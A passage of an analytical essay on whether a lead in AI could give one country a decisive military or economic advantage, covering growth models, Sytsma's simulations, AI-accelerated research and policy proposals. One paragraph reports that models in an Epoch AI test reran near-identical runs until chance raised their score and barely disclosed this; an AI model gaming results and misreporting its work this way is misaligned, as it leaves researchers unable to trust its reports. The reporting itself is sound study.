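| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Missile defences might stop a few surviving missiles, which improves the attacker's odds. The launchers' chances of survival are also not fully independent, because a new way of tracking them could reveal almost all of them at once. That is the most serious possibility, and an attack on the enemy's command systems could have a similar effect. But no government could rehearse such a strike, and its leaders would have to risk their cities on a system that had never faced a real enemy. The strike would also require satellites, sensors and missiles that take years to build, so a seven-month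 lead in models would contribute little by itself.

A disarming strike would be the clearest case of a decisive advantage, and rivals may prepare for one even if the leader never becomes able to carry it out. A government that fears for its launchers can build more of them, as China is doing. It can also plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm. The leader would then face a larger nuclear force that is quicker to fire and that it still could not destroy.

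## Whether an early lead grows or fades

A country could gradually move beyond its rivals' reach, without attacking anyone, if its lead in AI helped it build a bigger one. So far the American lead over China has stayed at several months, because American labs release new models about as fast as Chinese labs match the old ones. That could change if AI began to do most of the work of improving AI.

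### Being ahead and being out of reach

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes this definition and asks whether the leading country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone, without breaking any international norm.

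*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) describes a milder condition. A country has a decisive economic advantage when the effects of its lead keep widening that lead and the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time. Such a country might still be unable to make others obey it, and Sytsma leaves open whether its wealth would turn into military power.

Simply being ahead, as the United States is now, is neither of these. For Sytsma, whether a lead is growing or shrinking matters more than its size.

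### A simple model of growth and decay

Let G be the size of a lead, s the yearly rate at which the lead adds to itself, and c the yearly rate at which rivals wear it down. Then

dG/dt = (s − c) × G.

If s − c is −0.3 a year, the lead halves every 2.3 years (ln 2 / 0.3). If it is +0.3, the lead doubles in the same time. A long lead that fades can therefore end up shorter than a short lead that grows:

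| Years from now | 24-month lead, s − c = −0.3 | 3-month lead, s − c = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 3 months |
| 2.3 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4.6 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6.9 | 3 months | 24 months |

Neither column looks much like the record since 2023. A better fit adds a constant, a, for the ground that the leader gains every year from having more chips and money, whatever the size of its lead:

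dG/dt = a + (s − c) × G.

If s − c is −0.3 and American labs gain an extra 2.1 months a year in this way (a = 2.1), the lead settles at seven months (2.1 / 0.3). If a were half again as large, the lead would settle at 10.5 months. If s were greater than c, the lead would grow without limit.

A lead that stays fixed in months can still become a growing gap in income if growth speeds up. Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists at the top of a hill, who stay the same number of seconds apart on the way down while the distance between them opens up. The table shows what a seven-month lag means for two otherwise equal economies on the same path:

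| Time in which the economies double | Leader's output, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 35 years (about 2% growth a year) | 1.01 |
| 5 years | 1.08 |
| 1 year | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2.2 |
| 1 month | 128 |

So a short lag can matter enormously, but only at rates of growth that no economy has come near.

Rivals might also catch up sooner when technology advances faster. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts this because leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so ideas would not escape 100 times as fast even if the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal. That seems right for know-how that people carry in their heads, but it is less convincing for distillation, which software can do, or for theft of a model's weights, which would give the thief all the progress up to that day at once.

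### Sytsma's 4,000 rivalries

Sytsma's study models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how many chips they have. A head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months opens these gaps. It then fades, and three feedback loops can keep the gaps growing:

- Better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
- Wide use of AI yields data and experience that improve it, and firms use better AI more widely.
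- Extra income pays for more chips, which allow more use, more learning and more income.

The second loop can outpace catch-up even when neither gap would grow by itself. Suppose the gap in quality and the gap in use would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year alone, but each also adds 0.3 times its own size to the other a year. The loop outpaces catch-up if the product of the two links (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is larger than the product of the two catch-up rates (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), as it is here. If the gaps start out equal, both grow at a rate of 0.1 a year.

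In the third loop, a chip shortage holds the leader back at first but can protect its lead later, because the richer bloc can pay for more new capacity.

Nobody knows how strong these loops are. Sytsma therefore drew their strengths at random from wide ranges, 4,000 times, and ran each rivalry for 20 years. Half the runs assumed that investment follows productivity quickly and half that it follows slowly. The table averages the two:

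| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed the share of leads that faded. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, even though its advantage counts as decisive under the formal definition.

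The first loop, in which AI improves AI, was at work in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The chip loop drove 80 of the other 82 runs, and learning from use drove two. A summary of the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to reach that gap as about 10 years with the first loop, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without it.

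Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Denial" slows the leader's research and its supply of chips. "Containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years:

| Response | AI improves AI | Other loops only |
|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
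| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Starting earlier made strong denial more effective against AI that improves AI, but the follower's early attempts still failed about three quarters of the time. Against the other loops, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, and it did far better than medium denial. Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than force therefore fits only part of the results.

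China also seems poorly placed to carry out denial against the United States. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, and the United States is cutting China off from them. China's closest equivalent source of leverage is its control of rare earths.

### What the ranges assume

The 96 per cent figure is largely a result of the ranges used in the simulations. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technological lead changes by itself evenly from −0.30 to +0.50 a year, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed that a lead reinforces itself. About 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. Reweighting the same runs to give a self-reinforcing lead only a one-in-ten chance would lower the overall share that reach that gap from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent.

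The negative end of the range has some evidence behind it, since economists usually assume that the results of research lose about 15 per cent of their value a year. The positive end has no precedent. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software is worth a doubling of compute every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms. The study then assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

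0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

The quarter is a guess, and people disagree about how much of a speed-up the leader can keep. The calculation also produces a fixed yearly addition to the lead, like *a* in the equation above, which would make the lead grow steadily. The model instead uses it as *s* − *c*, which makes the lead grow faster and faster when it is positive.

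The ranges for learning from use are also generous. The two links multiply to 0.25 at their midpoints, more than twice the strongest catch-up the ranges allow (0.30 × 0.36, or 0.11). Many of the leads that faded probably faded only because chips ran short.

A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. RAND, which also published Sytsma's study, estimated in a separate analysis that fully autonomous AI would add an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth compared with AI that only assists people, and called this an upper bound. If the leader had fully autonomous AI for 20 years and the follower had only assistive AI, the leader would end up about 2.1 times as rich, which would be a huge shift in power but far less than a hundredfold gap.

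Sytsma does not present the results as a forecast. The model leaves out armies, allies and third countries, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. It also keeps the rate of catch-up constant however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, a runaway lead would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very large gap.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

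The strongest of Sytsma's loops is recursive self-improvement. It can widen a national lead only if AI speeds up AI research and rivals don't get the same help.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Huxiu, AI completed 91.3 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind by September, but only 11.9 per cent of changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Yet in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

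Both statements can be true. AI may do a growing part of the work while overall progress stays on its old trend, either because the remaining human steps limit how fast the work goes or because each advance is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the success of products Google had just launched, while the safety report had to assess a risk.

To test whether models can make discoveries of their own, Epoch AI gave two of them 3,000 hours each on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a better way to refine a trained model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

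Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups disclosed little or none of this. A lab that used such a model for research would have to check everything the model reported. Two newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human method, and they still did not match it.

In the case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from July 2026, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had written the original papers rejected the results. Agents do much better when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Some AI research can be checked this way, such as making a given program run faster, but a computer can't check a decision about which idea deserves a month of a lab's chips.

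The best evidence on the other side is an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, that AI alone is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times. They all now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

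This was a sudden change, since Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their forecasts had hardly moved. A forecast that moves this far because of one uncertain estimate could move back. Still, the estimate covers a whole lab's output, which a test on a single task cannot. Epoch AI's test also used models that were no longer the newest when the results came out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

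If METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up is right, American labs working that much faster than Chinese labs for a year would gain 8.4 months (12 × 0.7) and roughly double their lead, provided nothing leaked. The measured lag shows no such jump and was, if anything, shorter in 2026 than before. The speed-up may be too recent to show, or smaller than METR thinks. Chinese labs may also be getting much of the same help. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs use American models to accelerate their own research.

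That last possibility matters most for national power. A tool that makes every lab faster brings powerful AI sooner but doesn't increase s, which measures only the leader's gain over its rivals. A lab would have to keep its best research model to itself to get the full benefit.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, makes the most detailed case for guarding the lead. In its first scenario for 2028, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. More countries want to partner with the United States, which enlarges the market for American AI and the coalition that writes the rules for it.

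In the second scenario, Washington has done little. Chinese labs have used smuggled chips, rented data centres and American models to stay only a few months behind. Beijing has put AI into its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has, and sells cheap models and data centres across poorer countries.

The paper predicts that the lead will grow because more compute and better methods reinforce each other. It also argues that a wide lead is safer, since labs in a close race have less time to test what they release.

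Anthropic would profit from nearly everything it asks for, including legal protection against distillation and government help with exports. This financial interest doesn't refute its argument, but the argument has weaknesses of its own.

Tighter chip controls alone would not secure the lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that they would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. If both countries know the same methods and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, that advantage amounts to a lead of only 10.6 months (12 × ln 11 / ln 15). The longer lead therefore also depends on keeping methods secret, which labs have done badly.

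The second scenario also seems to conflict with the claim that model quality is the most important front. In that scenario, American models are still the best, but the United States loses ground because China uses AI more widely and sells it more cheaply. A government worried about that outcome might do better to focus on adoption.

A long lead over China would not slow the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with one another by releasing new models every couple of months. The lead would give them more time for safety work only if something made all three slow down.

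### A wait of 60 to 90 days

According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that Congress bar a lab from using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a limit on AI's abilities that rises in steps.

The wait seems to use up a substantial part of a six-to-nine-month lead, since it is between a fifth and a half as long. In cyber security, where a lead may matter most, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

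But a lab would not stand still during the wait, because its staff could carry on with the previous model. What it loses is the extra speed:

progress lost = length of the wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days | 30 days |
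| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.7 in total, as Lifland and colleagues infer, a single new model probably adds much less than that, and waiting to use it would set a lab back only days or a few weeks today. The setback grows as AI takes over research, which is also when checking each new model carefully would matter most. Unlike a constant delay in release, these setbacks add up, because each wait slows work on the next model. Even with the waits, a lab whose research speed doubled with every model would pull away from a rival that had no such models.

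Much would depend on whether the lab is allowed to sell the model in the meantime. If it is, a Chinese lab could use a false account to do research with the model before the model's maker is allowed to.

### A rival that fears losing for good

Sytsma's results imply that if a lead might become permanent, the country that is behind does best to act while the gap is small, before anyone can tell whether it will grow.

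A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose that a government puts the harm of permanent defeat at 100 and the cost of drastic action at 10. Acting makes sense if

chance of permanent defeat × share of defeats that the action prevents × 100 > 10.

In Sytsma's runs with AI that improves AI, strong denial prevented about 25 per cent of hundredfold gaps when it began early and 12 per cent when it began at a fivefold gap. With these figures, the government should act early if it thinks defeat is more than 40 per cent likely. If it waits until the gap is fivefold, it should act only if it thinks defeat is more than 83 per cent likely. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent should therefore act early, but should not act if it has already waited that long.

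The follower might take drastic action by dropping its own safety rules, putting far more money into chips, stepping up espionage or sabotaging data centres. At the extreme, it might blockade Taiwan, whose factories make most of the leader's advanced chips. Neither Sytsma nor Forethought models a military response, although a country about to outgrow all the others would have good reason to expect one.

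Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It might do so once it exists, but the dangerous time is before then, when the trailing country can still act and believes its position will only get worse. Official talk of locking in a lead increases the danger because it makes the trailing country think permanent defeat is more likely, even if the lead never materialises. Evidence that rivals usually catch up reduces the danger, since a government that expects the gap to close can wait.

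China's government does not yet act as if it expects to lose the AI race for good within a few years. It discouraged Chinese labs from buying the H200 chips that Washington let Nvidia sell, whereas a government that expected to lose that soon would have bought every one it could. Beijing may have feared dependence on American suppliers more than falling behind, but that too would be the choice of a government planning for a long contest.
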